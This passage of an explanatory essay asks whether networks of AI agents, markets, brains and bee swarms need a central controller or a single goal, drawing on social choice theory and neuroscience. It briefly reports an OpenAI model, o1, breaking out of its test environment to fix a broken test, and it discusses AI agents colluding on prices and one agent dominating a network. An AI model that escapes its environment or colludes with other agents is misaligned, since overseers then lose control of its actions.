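Another objection to Drexler's model is that people won't be satisfied with services. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs that act on their own, called agents, will beat those that only advise people, partly because agents are more efficient when they don't have to wait for approval. An AI that repairs a company's software in 200 steps of five seconds each would finish in about 17 minutes. If an employee spent a minute approving each step, the job would take more than three and a half hours. Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent, because deciding what to investigate and what to learn from are actions too, and an AI can get better at them with practice.

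The essay *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a hotel asks a very capable AI for the best plan to fill its rooms, that plan may well be to let the AI set the prices and answer the guests. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven. It mentions an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

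Drexler has a partial answer. He accepts that speed will favour direct AI control in missile defence and financial trading. But he thinks people usually have time to make strategic decisions themselves, and that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. His model also allows agents, provided that their tasks are bounded. An AI that repairs software for a whole day without asking anybody is an agent, but it can still stop when the software works.

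So the objection is right about autonomy, and companies now sell agents that work for hours with little supervision. It is less clear that competition favours open-ended aims. The best argument that it does is that an investor, unlike a customer who wants a translation finished, may want more money without limit, and would pay well for an AI that kept finding new ways to make it. Drexler recognises that such money-maximisers present "particularly difficult problems", and his model doesn't remove the incentive to build them.

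A network of agents with open-ended aims may still have no common aim. If 10,000 agents each try to enrich a different owner, most of them are competing. Branwen's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that Drexler's services are safe than to doubt that the network can work without a common goal. For the network to have such a goal, one agent would have to dominate the others, many would have to combine, or the network would have to develop goals of its own, as Schneider expects.

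### When one model can do most of the jobs

Single models have become much more general since Drexler wrote in 2019. He found it difficult to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. People now use the same model to translate poetry, prove theorems, write software and discuss their holidays. Tomašev and colleagues also relied partly on the limits of single models. They wrote that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. Leading agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

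This weakens the claim that general intelligence will come first from a patchwork. One frontier model could now do the work of A, B, C and D. Dividing the work can still help, because several agents can work at once, cheap models suit easy jobs, and some agents have access to private data or machines that others don't. An independent agent is also more useful for checking a report than the agent that wrote it. But these advantages don't show that only a network can be generally intelligent.

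Drexler's distinction between broad knowledge and broad aims has held up better. A general model may answer millions of separate requests in a day, each a bounded task for a different customer, but its generality doesn't give those customers a shared purpose. People are also general intelligences, and their economy has never had a common goal.

However, general models make it easier for a few systems to occupy most of the network. Drexler thinks that collusion between AIs is fragile and that diversity helps to prevent it, but thousands of agents built on the same model would not be very diverse. They might even collude without communicating. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by observing the market. If prices reliably returned to that level whenever something disturbed them, the market would have acquired an implicit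 goal.

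## Does consistent choice require a single goal?

In Hayek's markets and Drexler's networks of services, the members can all want different things. Such a group might make self-defeating choices whenever it has to decide as a whole. A single explicit goal would prevent this, but economists and philosophers disagree about whether a group needs one and what it would have to give up to get it.

### Three countries and a ship

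Suppose that three countries own a research ship and decide by majority vote where to base it. They rank the possible ports like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | A | B | C |
| Country 2 | B | C | A |
| Country 3 | C | A | B |

Each country's ranking is consistent. But countries 1 and 3 prefer A to B, countries 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and countries 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, much as the majority's judgments contradict each other in Pettit's discursive dilemma.

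The ship starts in port A, and each move costs £1 million. Somebody proposes moving it to C, and two of the three countries think the move is worth the money. Somebody then proposes B, and again two countries are in favour. Then two countries vote to go back to A. The ship is where it began, and the countries are £3 million poorer. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, because anyone who profits from the moves can keep proposing them.

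Real countries would probably notice and limit themselves to two votes. That would save money, but it would let whoever sets the order of the votes choose the port. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C, so the ship ends up in C. If B faces C first, it ends up in A, and if C faces A first, it ends up in B.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a better voting rule cannot eliminate this problem. His theorem covers rules that combine the members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow wanted such a rule to work for every combination of rankings, to put X above Y whenever all the members do, to rank X and Y based only on how the members rank those two, and to let no single member dictate the result. No rule that meets all these conditions can guarantee a complete ranking that never runs in a circle.

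Arrow's rules ignore how strongly the members feel. Country 3 might hate port B, while the others hardly care where the ship goes. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even if the group knows how strong each member's preferences are, the impossibility remains as long as nobody can compare one member's strength of feeling with another's.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi had found out in 1955 what form this exchange rate must take. As Karni and Weymark (2024) explain, his theorem has two conditions. Each member, and also the group, must maximise *expected utility*, which means giving every outcome a score, multiplying each score by the outcome's probability, and choosing the option with the highest total. The group must also respect its members' unanimous views. In the version that Mongin (1994) uses, this only means that if every member is indifferent between two options, the group is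 too. The group's utility $U$ must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

$$U = a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + \dots + a_nu_n + b,$$

where the $a$'s are the weights and $b$ is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

Suppose a coastal country and a mountainous one will share a satellite. It could watch for storms, for avalanches, or for both a little less well.

| Satellite | Coastal country's utility | Mountainous country's utility | Sum with equal weights | Sum if the coast counts triple |
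|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storms | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Avalanches | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 7 | 5 | 12 | 26 |

With equal weights, they should build the satellite that does both jobs, and if the coast counts triple, they should build the one for storms.

The formula has to be a weighted sum because the group must be indifferent between two options whenever both countries are. Suppose a fourth satellite is worth 5 to the coastal country and 4 to the mountainous one. For each country, that equals the average value of a coin toss between the storm satellite and the avalanche satellite, so the group must be indifferent between the fourth satellite and the coin toss. Its score for the fourth satellite must therefore be halfway between its scores for the other two, which is 9 with equal weights. A formula that wasn't a weighted sum would fail some test of this kind.

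The economist Peter Diamond made a well-known objection to the theorem in 1967 that also involves a coin toss. If two patients need the same kidney equally badly and have equal weights, the weighted sum is the same whether a doctor gives it to one of them or tosses a coin. Many people would think the coin toss is fairer, because it gives both patients a chance. A group that shared this view would not be maximising expected utility, but it would be harsh to call it confused.

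Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require a central mind. The two countries could write the weights into a treaty, and either country's computers could then use them to evaluate the next satellite. The group would have a consistent, explicit goal without a central controller. A global brain could get such a goal from an agreement like this as well as from Goertzel's AGI.

Heylighen's objection that the whole is too complex for a utility function still applies. Agreed weights therefore look most useful for limited decisions that several parties must make together, such as choosing a satellite.

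### Where the weights come from

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. On its own, the condition about indifference even allows a negative weight, which would make the group want the opposite of what one member wants. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, mentions a stronger condition that makes every weight positive: if some member prefers one option to another and nobody prefers the second, the group must prefer the first.

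Weights are also meaningless without a common scale. The mountainous country could multiply all its scores by 100 without changing any of its own choices, but it would then dominate a simple sum. One solution is *relative utilitarianism*, which rescales everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1 before adding them up. Karni and Weymark build on Harsanyi's theorem to characterise this rule. Under it, the storm and avalanche satellites get 1 point each and the joint one gets about 1.3.

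The members could bargain instead. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the option with the highest product of gains, where each side's gain is measured from what it would get if the talks failed. If failure means no satellite at all, the products for the storm, avalanche and joint satellites are 0, 0 and 35, so the countries build the joint one. Nash's method also implies weights for the countries, inversely proportional to their gains. The coastal country gains 7 and the mountainous country gains 5, so their weights are in the ratio 5 to 7.

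Suppose the coastal country could also launch a cheap storm satellite alone, worth 6 to it and nothing to its neighbour. The joint satellite would then bring the coastal country a gain of only 1, and the product would fall to 5. The highest product now comes from a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the joint satellite and a one-third chance of the original storm satellite. This lottery is worth an average of 8 to the coastal country and 3.3 to the mountainous one, so their gains are 2 and 3.3, and the weights change to 5 and 3. The weights change because the coastal country has a better alternative if no deal is reached, even though storms are no more dangerous than before.

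Bargaining can therefore merge separate aims into a common goal without a central mind, but the goal will reflect the members' power. In a global brain, people who couldn't earn a living outside the network would bargain from a weaker position than the companies that ran it. Members would also have to keep their promises once they no longer needed each other. Two AIs might ensure this by building a successor that pursued the agreed weighted sum and giving it control of everything they had. But the successor would be a central mind, even though neither original AI had dominated the other.

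### When members disagree about the facts

The two countries agreed on the probabilities, but Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that, in practice, people who all want peace and prosperity have very different views about how to achieve them.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved a limit on groups that combine their members' beliefs into a group belief, combine their values into group values, and then maximise expected utility. If such a group must adopt any belief that all its members share, and must never choose an option when every member thinks another is better, it has to take its beliefs from a single member.

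In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) reached a similar result by combining whole preferences instead of combining beliefs and values separately. If the members differ enough, the group must have a dictator. His later paper *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* includes a version for two members who disagree about both probabilities and values. If the group must prefer whatever both members prefer, one of them must determine all its beliefs and values. If the group must also side with a member who has a preference when the other is indifferent, even a dictatorship fails, because the group would be indifferent whenever the dictator was.

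Gilboa and colleagues use a duel to show what goes wrong. Two gentlemen can fight at dawn or back down. Each scores winning at 1, losing (fatally) at −5, and no duel at 0, and each is 85% sure that he will win. To each of them the duel is worth

$$0.85 \times 1 - 0.15 \times 5 = 0.1,$$

so they both want to fight. But somebody will win and somebody will die, so with equal weights the group's total is −4 whatever happens. A group that maximises this total must forbid a duel that all its members want.

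Unequal weights don't help much. Suppose the group adopts the first gentleman's belief that he has an 85% chance of winning. It will still reject the duel unless he also has about 97.6% of the weight, which would make him nearly a dictator. The theorem applies to every pair of options, not just this duel, and other choices would rule out giving the second gentleman even the remaining 2.4%.

Disagreement about probabilities is a more serious difficulty for a global brain than a conflict of values. Under Harsanyi's theorem, billions of people with different values can share a goal, but only if they agree on the probability of everything that affects their choices. Otherwise, the group would sometimes have to choose against the preference of every member.

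### Which agreements a group should respect

Gilboa and colleagues think it should. In the duel, the gentlemen agree only because their opposite beliefs happen to cancel out their opposite values. Gilboa and colleagues say they object only to using this kind of agreement to justify a duel, not to duels themselves.

They therefore require the group to respect unanimity only when the members agree on the probabilities that matter to the choice. This covers a bet on a fair coin but not the duel. Under this weaker condition, the impossibility disappears. The group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities must be a weighted sum of theirs, which still allows a dictator but no longer requires one. Gilboa and colleagues also found this encouraging for politics, because a president who had won by a small majority might feel excused from representing the minority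 if it really were impossible to combine everybody's preferences.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes that a unanimous choice should count only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The duel fails this test as well, because the first gentleman should fight only if his chance of winning is at least five in six, and the second only if the first's chance is at most one in six.

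Averaging beliefs can go wrong even when the members agree. Suppose that one of three pumps, X, Y or Z, is broken. One AI agent has found that X works, so it gives Y and Z a 50% chance each. Another has found that Y works, so it gives X and Z a 50% chance each. Both give Z a 50% chance, so any average of their beliefs does too. But together they have ruled out X and Y, so the broken pump must be Z. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this objection to Gilboa and colleagues' condition, and adds that whoever combines the beliefs could detect the private information by looking at what each member has ruled out.

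Dietrich found a related problem with how averaged beliefs respond to news. In his version of the duel, the second gentleman doesn't mind dying, and he may have a superior weapon. Then both men learn that he doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, the group should rule out the possibilities in which he has the weapon and scale up all the others in proportion. But if the two men update their own beliefs and the group then takes the average, it gets a different answer. Dietrich's alternative is to combine beliefs *geometrically*. For two members with equal weights, the group multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to total 100%. The duel's value to the group comes out as follows:

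| How the group combines beliefs | Before the news | After the news | What Bayes' rule requires after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.75 | −0.19 | 0.08 |
| Geometric | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A group that averages would plan to permit the duel if there was no special weapon, then forbid it on learning that there was none. Because the group can't keep to its own plans, somebody could exploit it by choosing when to tell it things. Dietrich proved that, among rules that respond smoothly to the members' preferences and respect unanimity when the members share all their beliefs, only geometric rules avoid this problem. Geometric rules also solve the case of the pumps, because multiplying by zero eliminates X and Y.

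Dietrich concludes that a group can be fully rational in the economist's sense without a dictator. But his rule is guaranteed to follow a unanimous choice only if the members agree about every probability, including those irrelevant to the choice. Its results can also change if somebody divides the same possibilities more finely.

Members and the group can allow for uncertainty about the probabilities by considering a range of them and leaving some options unranked. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, found that this helps less than one might hope. Suppose two people both think the chance of a flood is probably between 10% and 30%, but one considers 20% most plausible and the other 22%. A group that always respects unanimity has to ignore one of them. If both people considered every figure in the range equally plausible,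 their ranges would overlap enough for the group to include both. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds the condition that the group may rank one option at least as high as another only if some member does. In almost every case, the group can then give weight to only one person.

A large group with varied beliefs therefore can't both maximise expected utility and always do what its members unanimously want, unless it has a dictator. Gilboa et al. and Dietrich would have it follow unanimous preferences only in some cases. The group could instead give up the single utility function.

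### Members with vetoes

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee in which every member has a veto. The committee has no utility function, but a money pump can't exploit it. In his example, one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and the other wants mushrooms. They will exchange a plain pizza for either kind, but they won't exchange either kind for the other.

Vetoes would also stop the research ship from going in circles. Country 1 would block any move from port A, country 2 any move from B, and country 3 any move from C. The countries would still disagree about the best port, but they wouldn't spend £3 million moving the ship back to where it started.

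Wentworth showed that such a committee can represent any system's preferences, as long as the number of options is finite and the preferences never run in a circle. Each member has a veto and an ordinary utility function. He suggested that people may work this way, with several competing wants, and make a change only when it suits all of them.

Markets are his most important example. Nobody can force a trader to accept a bad deal, so every trader has a kind of veto. The market as a whole has no utility function, because its behaviour depends on who has the money. Suppose a bold investor and a cautious one start with equal wealth. If the bold investor's bets pay off, that investor will hold more of the money and the market as a whole will take more risks, but if the bets fail, it will take fewer. Two markets with the same prices today may therefore choose differently, depending on their histories.

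This helps Drexler's case, since it shows that a network of AI services with different customers need not defeat itself. But vetoes strongly favour whatever is already happening. Heylighen's 100 overpumping farmers would all gain from a limit, so none of them would veto it. But if one farmer had a well so deep that the falling water level did him no harm, the limit would leave him worse off, and he could block it. The other 99 would have to pay him to agree. If eight billion people each had a veto, at least one of them would lose from almost any change and could block it in the same way.

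### Whether gaps in preferences are a flaw

AI researchers have often argued that a sufficiently capable AI will have to maximise expected utility, because otherwise it will predictably throw away things it wants. They often cite "coherence theorems" (roughly, theorems about consistency) in support. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) examined the theorems they cite and argued that none of them shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses.

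The best known is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which shows that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. It doesn't show that an agent that violates one of them will lose anything. Thornley focuses on *completeness*, the condition that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

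Indifference differs from having no preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever one gains an extra dollar. But if she can't decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make her choose it. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. A committee whose members have vetoes has the same kind of gap, because a slightly better mushroom pizza won't win over the member who wants pepperoni.

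A gap can apparently lead to a money pump. She trades the egg and a dollar for the album, which she doesn't consider worse, and then trades the album for the egg alone, which she doesn't consider worse than the album. She has lost a dollar. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. She never has to act against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg to the album. He proves that this works in general if her preferences aren't circular and she knows what trades are coming and can plan ahead. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up to his essay, gives a more precise statement of the claim he was attacking and proves that it is false in general.

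The same policy would help the three countries with the ship, but it would make them act against a majority. After moving from A to C, they would refuse to go on to B, because they had already given up A, which most of them prefer to B. Yet most of them also prefer B to C. Circular preferences are therefore a problem for a group that wants to choose consistently, but gaps in its preferences need not be. A global brain could leave many questions undecided without making self-defeating choices, as long as it remembered what it had turned down.

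### Why members with vetoes might merge

Four months after Thornley's essay, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit Nate Soares with persuading him that members with vetoes can usually do better by giving some of them up. They use themselves as an example, sharing a pizza and scoring the toppings like this:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
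| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David receive random offers to exchange their pizza for another. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they miss some chances to get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. They would choose the probabilities so that they got anchovy as often as before. Suppose the contract leads to ten extra changes from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni. John loses 10 points on the first set and gains 20 on the second, while David gains 20 on the first and loses 10 on the second. Both are 10 points better off, and overall, ten pepperoni pizzas have replaced ten mushroom ones.

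Wentworth and Lorell argue that members will go on signing such contracts until no more gains are available, and that by then the group will behave as if it had a single utility function. They say this means that if a market doesn't behave like a single agent, somebody could in principle arrange the missing contracts and charge a fee.

This doesn't refute Thornley, because his policy stops an agent from losing what it already had, while the contracts let a group gain something it would otherwise have missed. His agent also knows what trades are coming, whereas John and David don't. So a group can have gaps without defeating itself, but its members may still have a reason to close them. If they do close them, a network like Drexler's could gradually acquire a common goal through ordinary contracts, without anyone designing the goal or any AI seizing control.

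Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an informal sketch and list several weaknesses. The bargaining could break down, and the members have to care about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they consider each trade. Above all, the argument assumes that the members have the same beliefs about which offers will come. If John expected many more chances to change from anchovy to pepperoni than David did, they might not find a contract that both considered fair. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help, but the impossibility theorems give some reason to doubt this, because members who disagree about probabilities can sign any number of bets and still not act like a single agent that respects them all.

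Differences in belief may therefore do more than differences in values to keep a global brain from merging into one agent. People differ widely in their beliefs, and so do companies with their own private data. But AI agents built on the same model and reading the same web pages would differ far less, and they could negotiate millions of contracts in minutes.

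## Do brains and swarms have a centre of control?

Billions of neurons or thousands of bees can settle on one course of action, although each has contact with only a small fraction of the others. Goertzel modelled his central AGI on the brain's conscious "theater", while Heylighen used the brain as his example of a network that nobody controls. Both could be right, because a brain could have such a theater without having a central controller.

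### Testing the global workspace

Neuroscientists have developed the idea of a global workspace into a testable theory. They propose that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain suddenly amplifies it enough to fill the workspace. They call this ignition, the word Beigi and Heylighen later borrowed. They think the most important region in the workspace is the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. A rival, integrated information theory, ties consciousness to how strongly a network influences itself as a whole. Its supporters expect to find such a network mainly at the back of the brain.

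The Cogitate Consortium brought supporters of both theories together with neutral researchers, and they agreed in advance which results would count against each theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the outcome in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They showed 256 people a series of faces, objects, letters and invented symbols, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and asked them to look out for a few particular ones. Neutral teams tracked blood flow in the brains of 120 of these people and magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains.

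| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what a person sees | The prefrontal cortex must hold it too | The back of the brain is enough | Both regions distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| How the brain keeps it in mind | A prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | Activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts | A prefrontal burst at the start but not at the end, and some lasting activity at the back |
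| Which regions synchronise | The prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly | Visual areas at the back, throughout | The agreed measure supported neither theory, while a second one found brief links with the prefrontal cortex |

The missing burst was the worst result for the workspace theory. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted bursts at both the beginning and the end. People notice when a face disappears, so the workspace should have registered it. The same method found this pattern in visual areas, so it was sensitive enough to detect one. Integrated information theory had an equally awkward problem, because it requires lasting synchrony at the back of the brain and none appeared.

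These results count more against the proposed location of the workspace than against the idea of broadcasting. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of either theory could keep its core and move it to different brain regions, and they give no overall verdict. The next round of tests will use monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record single neurons more freely. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published the plan in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

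Even full confirmation of the workspace theory would not have shown that the brain has a controller. In the theory, the workspace is a process that links many brain regions, and its prefrontal neurons broadcast information without adding any. Goertzel wants his AGI to do much more than broadcast problems, because it would also understand them and have goals of its own. The theory therefore supports a shared channel for the global brain, but not a mind in charge of it.

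### Split brains

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The operation is close to a direct test of what unifies a mind. Each hemisphere sees the opposite side of the visual field and mostly controls the opposite hand, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, describe a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but had no idea why. Many researchers concluded that the operation had left him with two minds.

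Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, disagreed. They tested two patients. As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field. But they knew when something had appeared on either side, and could recognise it far more often than chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious person.

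In their reply, *Unifying control over the body* (2018), Volz, Hillyard and colleagues suggested that the two hemispheres had learned to give each other hints, which they call cross-cueing. For example, a tiny eye movement could let one hemisphere know where the other had seen something. They describe an earlier patient, LB, who could name any number from 2 to 9 that researchers flashed to his mute right hemisphere, but took longer to name the larger ones. He admitted that he had counted silently until a number "stood out". Volz and colleagues add that each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, and that the operation spares connections deeper in the brain.

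If Volz and colleagues are right, a person can behave almost normally while two separate minds coordinate through a shared body. This is close to stigmergy and presumably fits Heylighen's view. The separation can even be an advantage. Volz and colleagues cite an experiment in which split-brain patients found a target about twice as fast when the researchers spread the search across both sides of the visual field. This did not help people with intact brains. A global brain that focused entirely on one problem might lose some of its ability to work on several at once.

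Researchers from both camps wrote the 2020 review and agreed that the evidence could not settle whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two. They noted that the workspace theory seems to favour two, because each hemisphere has its own prefrontal cortex. An ordinary brain would then have two possible centres that work as one because they are so well connected. This would fit Goertzel's idea that a community of AGIs could form a single centre, provided they were connected as closely.

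In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) studied how close that connection has to be. They tested three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum and one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it. In one test, a researcher touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same spot on either that hand or the other one. A fully split patient, TJ, was right 26 times out of 26 on the same hand but only 4 times out of 30 on the other, no better than guessing. BT scored 10 out of 10 on both.

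BT passed every test as if his whole corpus callosum were intact, although Bekir and colleagues had expected his remaining fibres to carry visual information but not touch. They suspect that his brain reorganised itself in the six years or so after his operation. Their fully split patients didn't show the unified control that Pinto and colleagues reported, though the study was small, with only three or four trials in some tests. One of these patients arranged coloured blocks perfectly with either hand.

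The operation cuts a connection between the hemispheres, not a controller, and the brain loses much of its unity. Leaving a centimetre of that connection intact may be enough to preserve the unity. This suggests that a global brain might gain more from better links between its parts than from a new central part. But the hemispheres also share a body and a past, so they have much in common before they exchange any information. Two companies with an excellent data link may lack that common ground and could still want to put each other out of business.

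TJ's behaviour also shows that the part of a system that speaks for the whole can be wrong about it. When she couldn't arrange the blocks with her right hand, she said that something was wrong with her vision, but she then made most of the patterns easily with her left. Her speaking hemisphere had confidently given a wrong explanation. An AGI that spoke for the global brain could do the same about events it had neither controlled nor understood.

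### The octopus and its arms

The octopus is a popular example of a mind without a centre, because most of its neurons are in its arms. According to *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, it has about 500 million neurons, with three-fifths in the arms and only 45 to 50 million in the central brain. About 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the arms and the lobes that process vision. That is one fibre for every 10,000 neurons in the arms, so the brain can receive only a summary of what the arms feel and can't send detailed commands to every muscle.

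An octopus's arms don't need detailed instructions from its brain. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* describes experiments in which researchers separated arms from the brain and stimulated them. The arms could still reach, probe, grip with their suckers and recoil from something unpleasant, and their movements resembled those of a whole animal. In an intact octopus, the brain seems to choose an action and send a general program to the arm, which determines where and how to carry it out.

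In *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms*, researchers hid objects under a dome with openings. The octopuses often explored the inside with three, four or five arms at once and held on to the outside with the rest. The arms' sweeps were only moderately good at finding the objects. The researchers think the arms may perform these sweeps with little help from the brain, although the experiments didn't test this directly.

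The octopus therefore supports Goertzel more than its reputation suggests. It has a locus of control that chooses its actions, though this part contains only about a tenth of its neurons. It also shows how much a centre can leave to other parts. An AGI could similarly ask every hospital to shorten its waiting times and let each one decide how, without knowing the details of how each one operates.

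However, an octopus's arms have no interests of their own, since all eight feed the same mouth. A hospital manager who receives a general instruction may want to protect a budget or embarrass a rival, and the vaguer the instruction, the more room the manager has to do so. A centre that directs people would need to give more detailed orders than the octopus's brain does, or give people better reasons to cooperate.

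### How honeybees choose a home

Honeybee swarms come much closer to Heylighen's ideal. In spring, several thousand workers leave their hive with the queen and gather in a cluster nearby. They have a few days to find a new home, and they go about it like this:

1. Several hundred of the oldest bees, the scouts, search for suitable holes.
2. A scout that finds one returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, which indicates its direction and distance. The better the site, the longer she dances.
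3. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site for themselves, and may dance for it too.
4. Each scout dances less after every visit to her site, and eventually stops.
5. Scouts from competing sites interrupt one another with stop signals. A scout butts a dancer with her head and gives a buzz that lasts about a fifth of a second.
6. When enough scouts have gathered at one site, they have a quorum. They return to the cluster and make a piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm up their muscles and get ready to fly.

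A single stop signal rarely ends a honeybee's dance, but several usually do. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) studied who sends these signals to whom in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*. They took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest holes and gave each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked the scouts at one box with pink paint and those at the other with yellow. Before the swarms had decided, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and 24 from scouts that had visited their own.

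After the decision, the bias disappeared. Dancers received 185 signals from the other side and 210 from their own, roughly in proportion to the number of scouts on each. By then the signals had a different use, since stopping every dance helps bring the scouts back in time for the flight. When Seeley and colleagues gave two swarms only one box, 26% of dancers received a stop signal before the decision, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. Bees evidently use the signal mostly against competing sites.

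Scouts silence each other even when both boxes are equally good, which is useful because a swarm has only one queen and can't split up to take both. In a mathematical model that Seeley and colleagues built, a swarm with too few stop signals gets stuck, with half its scouts committed to each box. With enough stop signals, whichever side gains a small lead by chance can suppress the other, and the swarm settles on one box at random. Swarms choose between mutually exclusive options like these every spring without any bee directing the rest, and the queen goes where the swarm goes. Goertzel's case for a central bottleneck looked most plausible for this kind of choice.

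Swarms also choose well. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) offered swarms five boxes, one excellent and four acceptable, and the swarms picked the excellent one in four of five trials. Swarms choosing at random would do at least that well in about one of every 150 such experiments.

Christian List, the theorist of group agents, helped to explain this success. In *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2009) simulated a swarm and found that scouts had to learn from one another's dances where to look, but judge the quality of each site for themselves. Suppose each scout has a one in ten chance of mistaking a damp hole for a dry one. If ten scouts inspect it independently, the chance that they all make the mistake is one in ten billion. If nine of them copy the first, it is still one in ten.

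A thousand AI agents built on one model would often lack this independence, because they could each inspect a problem separately and still make the same mistake.

### The equation that bees and neurons share

When a monkey has to decide whether the dots on a screen are drifting left or right, some of its neurons accumulate evidence for "left" and others for "right". The decision comes when one group's activity reaches a threshold. Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues (2009), in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, noticed that insect colonies choose nests in much the same way, with groups of scouts instead of groups of neurons. A standard model of the neurons, leaving out random noise, is

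$$\frac{dy_1}{dt} = I_1 - k y_1 - w y_2, \qquad \frac{dy_2}{dt} = I_2 - k y_2 - w y_1.$$

For a swarm, $y_1$ and $y_2$ would be the strength of support for two sites, and $I_1$ and $I_2$ the rates at which evidence for them arrives. The leak, $k$, measures how quickly support fades by itself, as it does when scouts tire of dancing. The inhibition, $w$, measures how strongly each side suppresses the other, as stop signals do. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows how the lead $x = y_1 - y_2$ changes:

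$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (I_1 - I_2) - (k - w)\,x.$$

Suppose the evidence favours the first site by one unit a minute, neither site leads at the start, and the swarm decides when one site leads by 20 units. If the leak is larger than the inhibition by 0.1, the lead never exceeds 10 units, so the swarm never decides. If the two are equal, the lead grows steadily and the swarm decides after 20 minutes. If the inhibition is larger by 0.1, the lead grows faster as it gets larger, and the swarm decides after only 11 minutes. But a lead that the worse site gained by luck would grow in the same way, so the faster swarm makes more mistakes.

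When leak and inhibition are equal, early and late evidence count equally. If both are also strong, the model comes close to the optimal compromise between speed and accuracy, where no other method could decide faster without making more errors. Raising the threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate. Marshall and colleagues showed that simple models of insect colonies can also achieve this optimum.

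Their result concerned what colonies could do, and later work has changed the details. In their optimal model of honeybees, scouts persuaded supporters of the other site to switch directly to their own. The 2012 study found that such a swarm would become deadlocked over two equal sites if support faded even slightly. Real scouts instead make bees that are dancing for the other site stop. The general resemblance between swarms and brains has therefore held up better than the first account of how bees choose a site.

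The members of such a system can be very simple. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) argues that an ant colony can choose well even if each ant only accepts or rejects an option, much as a neuron either fires or doesn't. If ten ants have standards from 1 to 10, a site of quality 7 satisfies seven of them and a site of quality 4 satisfies four, so the colony prefers the better site although no ant has compared the two. Colonies can also outperform their members. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) notes that a lone ant chooses worse as the number of options grows, and that colonies are less affected.

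### Ants that walk in circles

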